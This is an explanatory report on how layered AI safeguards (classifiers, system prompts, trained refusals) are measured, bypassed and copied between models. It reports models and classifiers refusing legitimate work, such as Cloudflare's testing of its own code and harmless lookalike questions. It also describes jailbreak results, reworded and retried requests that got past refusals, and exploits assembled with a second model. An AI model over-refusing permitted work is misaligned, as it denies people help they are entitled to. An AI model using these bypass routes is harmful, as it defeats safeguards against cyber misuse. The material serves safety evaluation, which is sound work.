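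A later pair of models gives a better idea of how much the classifiers hinder ordinary work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* introduces Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which again share their weights. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on. With Opus 4.8 completing the tasks that the cyber classifiers blocked, the safeguards seem to have lowered the score by about five percentage points. Fable 5.1 would still have served a programmer doing similar work better than Fable 5, which scored 42.0%.

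### Attempts to get past the classifiers

The launch announcement says that an outside bounty programme, which paid people for successful jailbreaks, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. According to the system card, that estimate of hours comes from the public part of the programme, in which participants attacked Opus 4.8 protected by the reused classifier and the new probe. Far fewer attempts were made on Fable 5.

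| Who tested | What they attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with an automated attacker | Fable 5 | Completed 5% of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | No jailbreak in 2,000 submissions |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two jailbreaks, each for one simple task, in about 100,000 attempts |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | A Firefox exploit, using an approach that took five days to adapt to the final safeguards |
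| Alice | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | No tasks completed, though blocking of borderline requests was inconsistent |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | Some harmful answers within hours, and some multi-step tasks partly completed after about two more days |

The bounty was easier to withstand than a real attack would be. Participants couldn't use the API, so they couldn't automate much of their work, and they couldn't go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic's automated attacker could go back, which makes its 5% success rate more informative. Some of the tasks it completed were simple and had legitimate uses.

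The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, provided the most independent evidence because it chose its own methods and wrote its own findings, although Anthropic published them in the system card. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. They then extended the jailbreak to tasks in which the model used tools. The model sometimes completed several malicious steps but didn't reliably finish long tasks, and the institute was still working on the jailbreak when Anthropic released the model. UK AISI warned that these results were interim and that the time its testers took did not measure the strength of the safeguards.

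Another outside partner, which Anthropic doesn't name, reported that Fable 5 complied with none of its single harmful cyber requests, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. UK AISI's testers, however, got answers to single questions within hours. The likely explanation is that the safeguards stop publicly known jailbreaks but are weaker against experts who develop new ones.

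Anthropic expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but doesn't claim they will stop everyone. It plans to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public. It aims to make attacks take enough time and resources that it can notice them before anyone can use them widely.

### Refusals without the added classifiers

Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attack, used Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, without the extra safeguards. Anthropic had given Cloudflare access so that it could look for flaws in its own software. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes running the model on more than fifty of its code repositories.

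The model still refused some of the work, but inconsistently. It declined to look for vulnerabilities in one project, then agreed to do so on the same code after an unrelated change to the project's environment. In another case, it found and confirmed several serious memory bugs but refused to write an exploit to demonstrate them, then gave a different answer when Cloudflare reworded the request.

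The change in environment may not have caused the first reversal. Cloudflare also found that an identical request could get different answers on different runs, so the model might have agreed on a second attempt even in the same environment. Neither explanation is reassuring, since an attacker can retry as easily as a defender can. Cloudflare gives examples but no refusal rates, so it is unclear how common these reversals were.

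Cloudflare concludes that the model's own refusals are real but can't serve as a complete safety boundary, and that a model with these abilities needs additional safeguards before general release. The refusals also interfered with legitimate work, since Cloudflare was testing its own code. The 407 flags in 410 attempts on ExploitBench suggest that Fable 5's classifiers are more consistent than the model's refusals, but they would probably have blocked Cloudflare's requests for exploits nearly every time.

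### How quickly this layer changes

The bypass that Amazon researchers reported in June led the US government to impose export controls and Anthropic to replace Fable 5's cyber classifier. By 30 June, the new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also raised more false alarms. Anthropic published no figure for the false alarms. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, which Anthropic already knew about and had trained the classifier to stop.

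Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) gives the centre's view only in Anthropic's words, and also attributes the 99% figure to the company.

In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. Over several weeks it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 could answer most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. It still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, by then Opus 5, because the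 same research can be used for medicine or weapons.

Anthropic says that the new biology classifier is better at telling benign requests from those with dangerous uses, and the more detailed rules make this plausible. But a classifier that had become more permissive would also have produced fewer fallbacks, and Anthropic published no figures for how many harmful requests the classifier missed before and after the change. It says only that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research.

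Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, with about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. The drop came from both better classification and a policy change that allowed the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic doesn't give separate figures for the two. The classifiers still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, because attackers often have only the compiled version, while defenders usually have the source code of their own software. They also block exploit development.

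Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the classifiers fire on all of the company's cyber tests and that the requests then go to Opus 4.8. It concludes that Fable 5.1 provides no advantage over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, but that can't be true of finding flaws in source code, which Fable 5.1 can now do without falling back. Without safeguards, the same weights caused a crash in 78.7% of the open-source programs tested, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic has decided that this ability is more useful to defenders than to attackers, but the June classifiers were meant to block it.

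According to its current user guidance, Anthropic also now charges for some requests that the biology, distillation and frontier-development classifiers block before the model has written anything. The charge is meant to discourage coordinated attacks, in which attackers send many requests to find out what gets through. Cyber requests blocked at the same stage remain free. Anthropic says the three categories it charges for have its lowest false-alarm rates, which implies that the cyber classifiers still block harmless requests more often.

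The trained refusals weakened slightly between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, while the safeguards around them were also changing. On the broad test of harmful requests, without a system prompt or the production classifiers, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time, about two percentage points less than Fable 5. Adding the system prompt from the Claude apps raised this to 99.53%. Many of the failures involved illegal drugs, in which the model declined to give a dose but then explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's graders deliberately counted such answers as harmful even when they discouraged drug use.

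Outside testers then spent more time on Fable 5.1 than they had on Fable 5. Trajectory Labs worked for about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, but never got a complete exploit from the model alone. In four sessions it got one by using a second, less capable model for the critical steps. Anthropic's policy permitted most of what Fable 5.1 contributed, such as general explanations and small utilities, and the model's classifiers blocked requests that stated the real goal.

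Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced similar results on their own, though it doesn't report testing this. If so, the four exploits were a minor failure of Fable 5.1's safeguards. They would matter more if only Fable 5.1 could have given the permitted answers. A classifier that judges one conversation at a time would have trouble stopping such exploits, because the harmful purpose appears only when someone combines the answers.

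## How can a tester tell which layer produced a refusal?

Refusals from different layers can have identical wording, so some companies label them. Anthropic's launch guide for Fable 5 explains that a classifier's block and the model's own refusal return the same code, and that a separate field names the classifier responsible. But that field can be empty when a block fits no named category, according to *Fallbacks*, a page of the manual for UK AISI's testing software Inspect. The field is also missing when a fallback model answers.

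Even an accurate label on a refusal would show only which layer acted. Another layer might have refused the same request if the first had not, and the tester can find that out only by switching layers off.

### The crossed design

In a crossed design, the tester sends the same requests to a system with each layer on and off, in every combination. Two layers give four configurations, and three give eight. The tester runs each request several times in each configuration and scores harmful and harmless requests separately, since a layer may increase refusals of both.

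The figures below are invented. They show refusal rates for 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| Configuration | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 60% | 2% |
| Model with system prompt | 80% | 6% |
| Model with classifier | 95% | 5% |
| Model with both | 97% | 9% |

Adding the classifier raises refusals of harmful requests by 35 points on the bare model, but by only 17 on a model that already has the system prompt. The prompt adds 20 points if added first and 2 if added after the classifier. Averaging over the two orders gives 26 points for the classifier and 11 for the prompt, which sum to the total gain of 37. Economists call these averages Shapley values.

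The order matters because the layers overlap. The bare model answers 40 of the 100 harmful requests. If neither layer ever makes the system answer something it would otherwise refuse, the rates imply the following split:

| Of the 40 harmful requests that the bare model answers | Number |
|---|---|
| Only the classifier stops them | 17 |
| Only the system prompt stops them | 2 |
| Either layer would stop them | 18 |
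| Neither layer stops them | 3 |

Either layer alone would block all 18 requests in the overlap, so these refusals can't be attributed to just one layer. Averaging assigns nine to each, which is reasonable, but a different rule would fit the data equally well, so there is no single correct figure for the classifier's share.

A deployer who is considering dropping the classifier needs the figure of 17, while one who has no safeguards yet and can add only one needs the figure of 35. Dropping the system prompt would reduce refusals of harmful requests by 2 points and refusals of harmless requests from 9% to 5%, a trade-off many deployers would accept.

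The classifier would probably also have stopped many of the 60 requests that the bare model refuses. To measure that overlap, the tester would need a version of the model without its refusal training, which outsiders can get only for open-weight models.

Removing one layer at a time takes less work, but the tester learns less. In the invented example, a tester using this method would attribute 17 points to the classifier and 2 to the prompt, leaving the other 18 unexplained. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026), which describes software checks around a business assistant, sets out a plan to switch off each check in turn and compare the result with the full system, but leaves the full study to future work. One of those checks is in the data-storage software, where the study's switches can't turn it off.

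Outside testers can sometimes rebuild part of a closed product. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) queried OpenAI's models and its public moderation filter separately, on the basis that ChatGPT users see a reply only if the model writes it and the filter doesn't flag it. This method works only if the public filter matches the one in the app, which is the study's inference from earlier research.

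### Asking more than once

Cloudflare found that a model can answer a request on one run and refuse it on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that an average of 7.8% of prompts flipped between refusal and compliance at temperature 0, the least random setting, and 19.4% at temperature 1. Testing each prompt only once misclassified 7.6% of them. The study recommends at least three runs per prompt, and ten or more before a decision to deploy. In the invented example, the system prompt adds 2 points to the classifier's effect, a difference of two requests, so a single run couldn't establish that the system prompt's effect was real.

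Small changes in wording add more variation. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) took requests that GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o had refused, such as those for ransomware notes and malware. He reworded each one 25 times, mostly in ways meant to preserve its meaning, and classified the 3,274 replies by hand.

| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 66 | 65 |
| Reworded requests refused | 94.7% | 95.6% |
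| Original requests with at least one rewording that got some help | 31.8% | 27.7% |

If every rewording had the same 5% chance of success, about 70% of the original requests would have had at least one success in 25 tries. Only about 30% did, so the successful rewordings were concentrated in a minority of requests. For each of these, about four of the 25 rewordings worked on average. A tester who tried each of these requests once would usually see a refusal and miss the weakness, even if the overall refusal rate they measured was accurate.

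The type of request mattered more than its wording. Rewording requests for ransomware notes got some help in 24% of attempts on GPT-4.1 and 16% on GPT-4o, but rewording requests for malware code never worked on either model. A test of mostly malware code requests would have made both models look more stable than they were.

Heverin calls the study exploratory. He reports no comparison that repeated the original wording, so some of the flips may be the randomness that *The Instability of Safety* measured. Some of the rewordings also asked for a high-level or non-operational description, so a model that answered them may have been responding sensibly to a milder request.

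Testing software can also repeat requests without the tester noticing. One of the agents that comes with Inspect retries a refused step up to three times by default, while another doesn't retry. If a model refused a request at random half the time, a test with the first agent would end in a refusal only about 6% of the time, because the model would have to refuse four times in a row, compared with 50% for the second.

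On long tasks, a model may start the work and refuse later. LatchBio tested Fable 5.1 on biology work and found that, on most of its benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. In the median case, the model had already run four commands. A tester who looked only at the first response would have counted these tasks as accepted.

### Scores that described two models

Independent testers had the same problem when they tried to measure Fable 5's abilities. They had no access to Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplies without Fable 5's classifiers, so they couldn't switch that layer off. When a classifier blocked a test question, they could let Opus 4.8 answer it or count it as a failure, and neither choice measured Fable 5 alone. By default, Inspect scores a refused task as zero, the same as a failed attempt.

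Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, counted the Opus 4.8 answers. Fable 5 came first on its index with 64.9 points, but about 8% of the tasks involved fallback. The rate was 9% for the academic questions in Humanity's Last Exam and 2% in Artificial Analysis's test of everyday professional work.

Vals AI, another testing company, scored the models both ways. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives the company's results for Fable 5, and Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives those for the later model.

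| Model and test | Fallback answers counted | Fallback answers scored as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 85.02% | 79.03% |

On GPQA Diamond, the scoring rule alone moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. The overall index barely changed, so anyone who saw only that figure would have had no reason to suspect a problem. On Terminal-Bench, fallback affected 23 of 267 tasks, and the drop in the score implies that about 16 of those 23 had succeeded.

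Testers running Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, tried to separate Fable 5's work from Opus 4.8's. About 35% of tasks triggered Fable 5's safeguards. The switch to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log, not in the answer, so the testers had to search for it. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate on diverted tasks was 17.6%. This difference doesn't cleanly measure the effect of switching models, because the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others.

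The most extreme case was ProgramBench, which asks models to reconstruct a program's source code from its compiled form. The Batch's chart shows a fallback rate of 100% on it. Machine Heart's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* reports that Fable 5 still topped the ranking. If Opus 4.8 supplied every answer, that result doesn't measure how well Fable 5 can do the task.

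Scores also changed when Anthropic replaced the cyber classifier. *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the model's score on Mercor's software-engineering benchmark fell by about 10 points after the re-release, to 54.8%. Almost all of the loss came from debugging with operational data, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. Tasks that involved connecting systems lost only 2 points, and results on Mercor's benchmark of professional office work were essentially unchanged. The comparison is close to a test of one layer, and the results fit Anthropic's statement that the new classifier flags more harmless debugging. But Mercor doesn't report the number of fallbacks, so the classifier's exact share of the drop is uncertain.

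### DeepSeek-R1 in the app and outside it

Open weights let testers examine layers that a closed product hides. People can use R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in DeepSeek's app, on another company's servers or on their own machines. The model avoids many political topics that are sensitive in China. These topics differ from the harmful requests elsewhere in this debate, but testers have the same trouble finding the source of a refusal.

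WIRED investigated DeepSeek R1 and found censorship in both the app and the trained model. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) later stated that the censorship seemed to be absent when the model ran locally. But Kowatek's *No, DeepSeek isn't uncensored if you run it locally*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, describes a local copy whose reasoning included an instruction to "avoid mentioning" events such as the Cultural Revolution. TechCrunch also found clear censorship in a copy on the servers of Groq, an American company, where DeepSeek's app filters don't apply.

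In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) confirmed that the behaviour persists in the downloadable model. They collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and three comparison models did not. R1's censorship rate on that set is 100% by construction, so they also wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the topics.

The researchers then sent the original 10,030 prompts to related models:

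| Model | Prompts censored |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, on Microsoft's Azure | 13.4% |
| Six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs | 0.15% to 0.30% |

The smaller models may explain some of the early confusion. Their names also include "DeepSeek-R1", and they run on much less powerful hardware than the original, so someone who tried "R1" on a laptop was probably using one of them. The table doesn't show the effect of moving R1 to another host, because these models have different weights from the original.

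R1 openly declined in only 2.7% of its censored replies. In the other 97.3%, it gave a stock answer favourable to China, so counting only refusals would have missed most of the censorship. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) studied only explicit refusals. To separate political refusals from safety refusals, they replaced each sensitive request with a neutral question about whether the model could discuss the topic, and treated a refusal of that question as censorship.

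Censorship also varies with the language of the prompt. R1 censored 99.6% of the collected prompts when they were translated into Chinese, but only 61.2% in Farsi. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese open-weight model, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

Naseh and colleagues don't give separate rates for censorship by DeepSeek's app and censorship in the weights, so it is harder to say how much the app adds. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's reasoning with its final answers on 99 heavily censored topics and found that the reasoning nearly always contained more words related to the question. Either training or a filter between the reasoning and the answer could cause this. Final answers are also usually shorter than the reasoning,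 so some of the gap would appear on any topic.

Error messages can give clearer evidence of which layer produced a refusal. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen3 Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, returned server errors for some sensitive questions about Taiwan. This suggests that a filter blocked the questions before they reached the model. The study used only cloud services, so it couldn't fully separate the effects of such filters from the model's own behaviour.

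### What a safety report should state

A reader should be able to rebuild the configuration from a test report. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4, an open-weight model, is a good example. CAISI names the processors, says that it followed the developer's recommendations for the system prompt and other settings, and describes the agent harness. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own benchmark results to check its setup for errors.

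For a hosted model, the report also needs the date and the host. When Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier on 6 August 2026, it changed its own platforms first, and Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft's service were due to follow. Two testers using different hosts could therefore have sent Fable 5 the same question on the same day and had it screened by different versions of the classifier. Inspect's fallback setting works only on Anthropic's own API, so the same test would record refusals on Bedrock where Anthropic's API returned answers from Opus 4.8.

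A tester's report should say which layer each result concerns. When OpenAI tested Claude models, for example, it described its jailbreak evaluations as tests of "trained-in safeguards". It also disclosed that correcting the automatic grader's errors changed one comparison between Claude and its own o3 model. A report should therefore explain who or what scored the replies and how often a human check agreed with the scores.

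Testers should publish the full system prompt, list the active classifiers and explain how they scored any fallback answers. They should also give the language, the number of runs per request, the range of wordings and any automatic retries. They should report refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests separately for each configuration.

Only the developer of a closed model can supply much of this information. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes that outsiders can't see which behaviour comes from the model's weights and which comes from external filtering. A developer could publish a table for its own product, like the one in the invented example, without releasing the weights or the classifier's rules.

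## Can refusal behaviour be copied to another model, and how quickly?

A company moving to a cheaper model, for example, may want it to refuse requests the way the old one did. The company can reuse the system prompt, put the same classifier in front of the new model, train the new model on examples of refusals, or add a safety direction to its weights. The last option needs little computing, but it requires full access to the weights and some skill in working with activations.

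### Reusing the prompt

A system prompt is text, so the company can copy it to a new model without any training or data, as long as it controls that model's prompt. The Harvard student's experiment showed that this can bring a model with little safety training close to the refusal rate of a safety-trained one.

Sample conversations can also be copied into another model's prompt. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, put five example exchanges in the prompts of base models, two of which showed how to respond to a harmful request. When those two replies declined and gave a reason, Llama 3.1 8B answered 4% and 3% of the requests in two harmful sets, and Mistral 7B answered 0% and 4%. Kim and Kim give no results without the two safety examples, and base models refuse some harmful requests anyway, so it's unclear how much the examples contributed.

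The new model receives exactly the same words but may follow them differently, as the ten models tested in one harness did.

### Reusing the classifier

A text classifier works in front of any model, but a probe that reads one model's activations won't work on another. A company that copies only the text classifier will miss anything that only the probe would have caught.

Replacing the model also removes the old model's own refusals. Suppose a classifier blocks 90 of 100 harmful requests and the old model refuses eight of the ten that get through, so the system answers two. If the new model refuses only one of those ten, the system answers nine, even though the classifier works as well as before.

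Developers usually keep their classifiers private, so other companies can't reuse them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models released in October 2025, is an exception. Each model receives a written policy along with the text to be judged, and reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. A company can therefore edit the policy and apply it to the next request, whereas a conventional classifier learns its policy from labelled examples and may need retraining to change what it blocks.

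This makes the rules easy to copy, but the copy may not apply them as accurately. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still do better, and that reasoning about every piece of text takes a lot of time and computing power. A company would also need to know the policy it wanted to copy. If a developer hasn't published its detailed rules on vulnerability research, for example, an outsider has to guess them from what the product blocks.

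### Training on refusals

Fine-tuning builds the refusal behaviour into the new model's weights, so it remains when someone changes the prompt or removes the classifier. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service.

Kim and Kim fine-tuned four base models, with 7 to 9 billion weights each, on 256 harmful requests and 1,024 ordinary instructions. They varied only the replies to the harmful requests, which were a set phrase such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", only the reason for refusing, or the phrase followed by the reason. They then tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound harmful, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?"

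| Replies used to train Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful requests answered (two test sets) | Harmless lookalikes answered (two test sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Set phrase, then reason | 2% and 2% | 39% and 41% |
| Set phrase only | 3% and 2% | 48% and 44% |
| Reason only | 2% and 6% | 71% and 60% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 4% and 5% | 80% and 72% |

A few hundred examples were enough to train a model to decline nearly all plainly worded harmful requests. But when the examples used the usual form of refusal, a stock phrase followed by a reason, the model also failed to answer about 60% of the harmless questions that resembled harmful ones. Asked how to blow up a balloon, it declined because this might involve "harm or damage". The model trained on refusals that gave only a reason explained how to inflate the balloon, and it answered a question about how to blow up a house by saying that this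 was illegal and dangerous.

The reasons seem to have improved Llama's discriminability. Its d′ was about 1.8 with the phrase and reason, and 2.1 or 2.6 with reasons alone, depending on the set of harmful requests. These figures use the first set of lookalikes and count anything short of a full answer as a refusal. Mistral's d′ rose less, from about 2.3 to 2.4 on the first harmful set. Most of its improvement on lookalikes therefore seems to be a change in criterion. Its compliance on the second harmful set also rose, from 0% to 6%.

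The problem also occurs with repeated openings other than an apology. When Kim and Kim began every reason with "Thank you for asking!", Llama answered just 44% and 46% of the lookalikes in the two sets. When they replaced the single refusal phrase with 15 different ones, it answered 55% of each set. A repeated opening seems to encourage the model to respond to surface features such as the word "kill".

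They tested this by adding the refusal phrase only to training replies about requests that contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model went from answering 88% of harmless "shoot" questions to 72%, while its answers to most other questions changed little. The result for "money" is less clear. The share of harmless "money" questions it answered fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the phrase was attached to any of the other four words.

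*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) mixed safety examples into ordinary fine-tuning data and found that adding too many made models refuse harmless queries.

### Restoring refusals that a model has lost

Restoring refusal in a model that used to refuse takes much less data. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned safety-trained models on harmful examples until the models answered almost every harmful request. The researchers then trained each model on a single exchange in which a user asks how to bypass security checks and the assistant briefly declines.

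| Model | Harmful requests answered at first | After harmful fine-tuning | After training on one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

For Llama 2 7B, this took one to two minutes on a GPU. GPT-4.1 needed ten examples, but only because that is the minimum for OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The models' scores on the tasks they had been fine-tuned for barely changed, but adding many more refusals lowered those scores.

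The time seems to cover only the training, not the search for a good example among 256 candidates. The choice of example affects how well the training works. In a similar test on Llama 2, the model still answered 16.4% of harmful requests after training on a refusal about malware, but none after training on the best general refusals.

Training on the same refusal example seems to have reactivated refusals that each model already had, rather than taught it what to refuse. The three models in the table ended at very different levels, each a little better than where it had started. If the example had taught them what to refuse, they should have ended up closer together. Zhang and colleagues offer the compatible explanation that different refusal examples change a model's weights in much the same direction, so one example can substitute for many.

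*When Safety Routing Breaks* also found that ten safety examples restored refusal in models fine-tuned on 100 harmless instructions, and that 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Some of the refusals returned without any further training. When the researchers made one Llama model begin its replies with "I'm sorry", the share of harmful requests it answered fell from 59.6% to 2.1%. In another version of the model, with less safety training, the share fell from 85.7% to 34.9%.

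A company that fine-tunes many versions of one model could also automate the repair. *HyperSafe* (2026) uses each version's activations to generate a small add-on for it, leaving its weights unchanged. On versions of Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B not used in its training, the add-ons reduced harmful replies from 19–31% to below 1%. Someone first has to train the generator on other fine-tuned versions, which takes more work than the quick repair itself.

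These results are encouraging for a company whose model lost its refusals by accident, but they are much weaker evidence of how fast someone could add refusals to a model that never had them.

### Adding a safety direction

Developers can also use the refusal direction, sometimes called a safety direction, to strengthen a model's refusals. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, call their method rank-one safety injection, or ROSI. They calculate the direction from 50 harmful and 50 harmless instructions, then make a permanent change to every weight matrix (a grid of weights) that adds to the activation passed between layers:

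*new weights = old weights + α × safety direction × average row of the old weights*

The number α sets the strength of the change. "Rank-one" means that the whole change is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has nearly 17 million weights, but two lists of 4,096 numbers specify how all of them change. For a typical input, the altered matrix pushes the activation slightly towards refusal.

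ROSI raised the refusal rate of Yi-6B-Chat from 81.3% to 99.5%, and that of Qwen2.5-3B from 89.8% to 99.6%. Scores on general tests barely changed. Compliance with harmless requests fell most in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 98.6% to 91.4%. The method requires no training, but Abu Shairah and colleagues don't report how long it takes.

In these tests, each model received its own direction, so the method amplified refusals that were already there. The researchers also tried it on Dolphin models, whose developer had fine-tuned them to ignore safety. They calculated the direction while a system prompt told the models to refuse harmful requests, then changed the weights and removed the prompt. The refusal rate of the 3-billion-weight model rose from 50% to 86%, but it fell to 33.6% when they calculated the direction without the prompt. The method had in effect moved part of the system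 prompt's influence into the weights.

ROSI did little to repair a model after ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning cut Llama 2 7B's refusal rate from 99.8% to 82.7%, and ROSI raised it only to 85.5%. Applying ROSI before fine-tuning left the refusal rate at 98.6% afterwards. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes a different repair, which puts the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned model's weights.

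### Using another model's direction

A direction is a list of numbers, so it can only be added to a model whose activations have the same length. Abu Shairah and colleagues found only two such models among those they considered, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. They tested each model with its own direction and then with the other's, measuring how often jailbreaks from two collections succeeded.

| Model and jailbreak collection | Original model | With its own direction | With the other model's direction |
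|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAN | 32.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, WildJailbreak | 81.2% | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, DAN | 42.0% | 21.7% | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, WildJailbreak | 83.3% | 72.6% | 76.9% |

The transfer worked both ways, and the smaller model did at least as well with the larger one's direction as with its own. But the two models come from the same developer and generation and probably share much of their training data, so this is one of the most favourable cases one could expect for copying between models.

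Refusal behaviour did not transfer between a less closely related pair of models. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) found a direction that strongly controlled refusal in LLaDA, a diffusion model, which starts with blanks and fills them in over several passes. The same direction made no measurable difference to refusals in Llama 3 8B, which writes from left to right like most language models. Because the test covered only one pair, it can't show whether the way the models generate text or their separate training was responsible. Either way, a direction can have different effects in two models even when their activations have the same number of values.

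In the preprint *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs*, the independent researcher Cristofano (2026) claims that refusal has a common structure across eight pairs of models.

### Other languages in the same model

Within the same model, a direction calculated from English prompts can work in other languages, though it may not work equally well in all of them. In LLaDA, it worked in both Chinese and English. In Yi-6B-Chat, ROSI with an English direction raised refusals of harmful Arabic requests from 34.6% to 77.8%, while a direction calculated from Arabic prompts raised them to only 50.9%.

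Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested languages with much less training text available. She added the English refusal direction to Qwen2.5-14B's activations and measured how often the model complied with harmful requests.

| Language | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% |

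Compliance fell by about twice as many percentage points in Bashkir and Tajik as in Belarusian. But the model still complied with more than 40% of harmful requests in each of those two languages, so a company that tested the copied refusals only in English would greatly overestimate how well they work. Directions calculated from Bashkir or Tajik prompts did not reliably control refusal in any of the languages tested. Ivanova suggests that the model's training data contained little of either language.

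She used machine translation and checked the results using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, which are related to the test languages or have influenced them. She may have missed some errors that made harmful requests harder for the model to recognise.

### The routes compared

| Route | What is copied | Time | Data | Access | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Instructions or sample replies | Not measured | None beyond the text | The new model's prompt | The old model's way of following the instructions |
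| Text classifier | Verdicts on text | Not measured | None to reuse one; a written policy for gpt-oss-safeguard | The classifier and the new model's traffic | The old model's own refusals and any checks on its activations |
| Fine-tuning a base model | Examples of refusals | Not measured | 256 harmful requests and 1,024 ordinary ones | Weights or a fine-tuning service | Many answers to harmless lookalikes, especially with set phrases |
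| Fine-tuning to restore refusals | Little, since the model's own refusals return | 1–2 GPU minutes for Llama 2 7B | One example, or ten for GPT-4.1 | Weights or a fine-tuning service | Almost nothing on the tasks tested |
| Safety direction | One list of numbers | Not measured | 50 pairs of prompts | Weights, and activations of equal length if the direction comes from another model | Some harmless answers in small models; protection in some languages |

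### Learning from another model's answers

Companies often use distillation to build a smaller or cheaper model from a stronger one's outputs. The new model may learn the stronger model's refusals along with its skills.

A model can pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs have no visible connection with the trait. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave one model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also became fonder of owls. This worked only when the two models had the same base model or closely matched ones. The effect therefore seems to depend on particular weights, so a company that trains its own model on a competitor's outputs probably wouldn't pick up refusals this way.

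Almost none of R1's political censorship survived distillation into the six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on its outputs. These models censored at most 0.30% of the political prompts that Naseh and colleagues had collected from R1's censored replies. The most likely reason is that few of the outputs concerned politics, so the models had little censorship to learn from.

Refusals of dangerous requests may be lost in the same way. Al Hasan and Biswas tested one of these models, DeepSeek-R1-7B, and found that it complied with far more harmful requests than an ordinary Qwen chat model of about the same size. They didn't report R1's own compliance rate, so the comparison doesn't directly measure how much refusal was lost in distillation.

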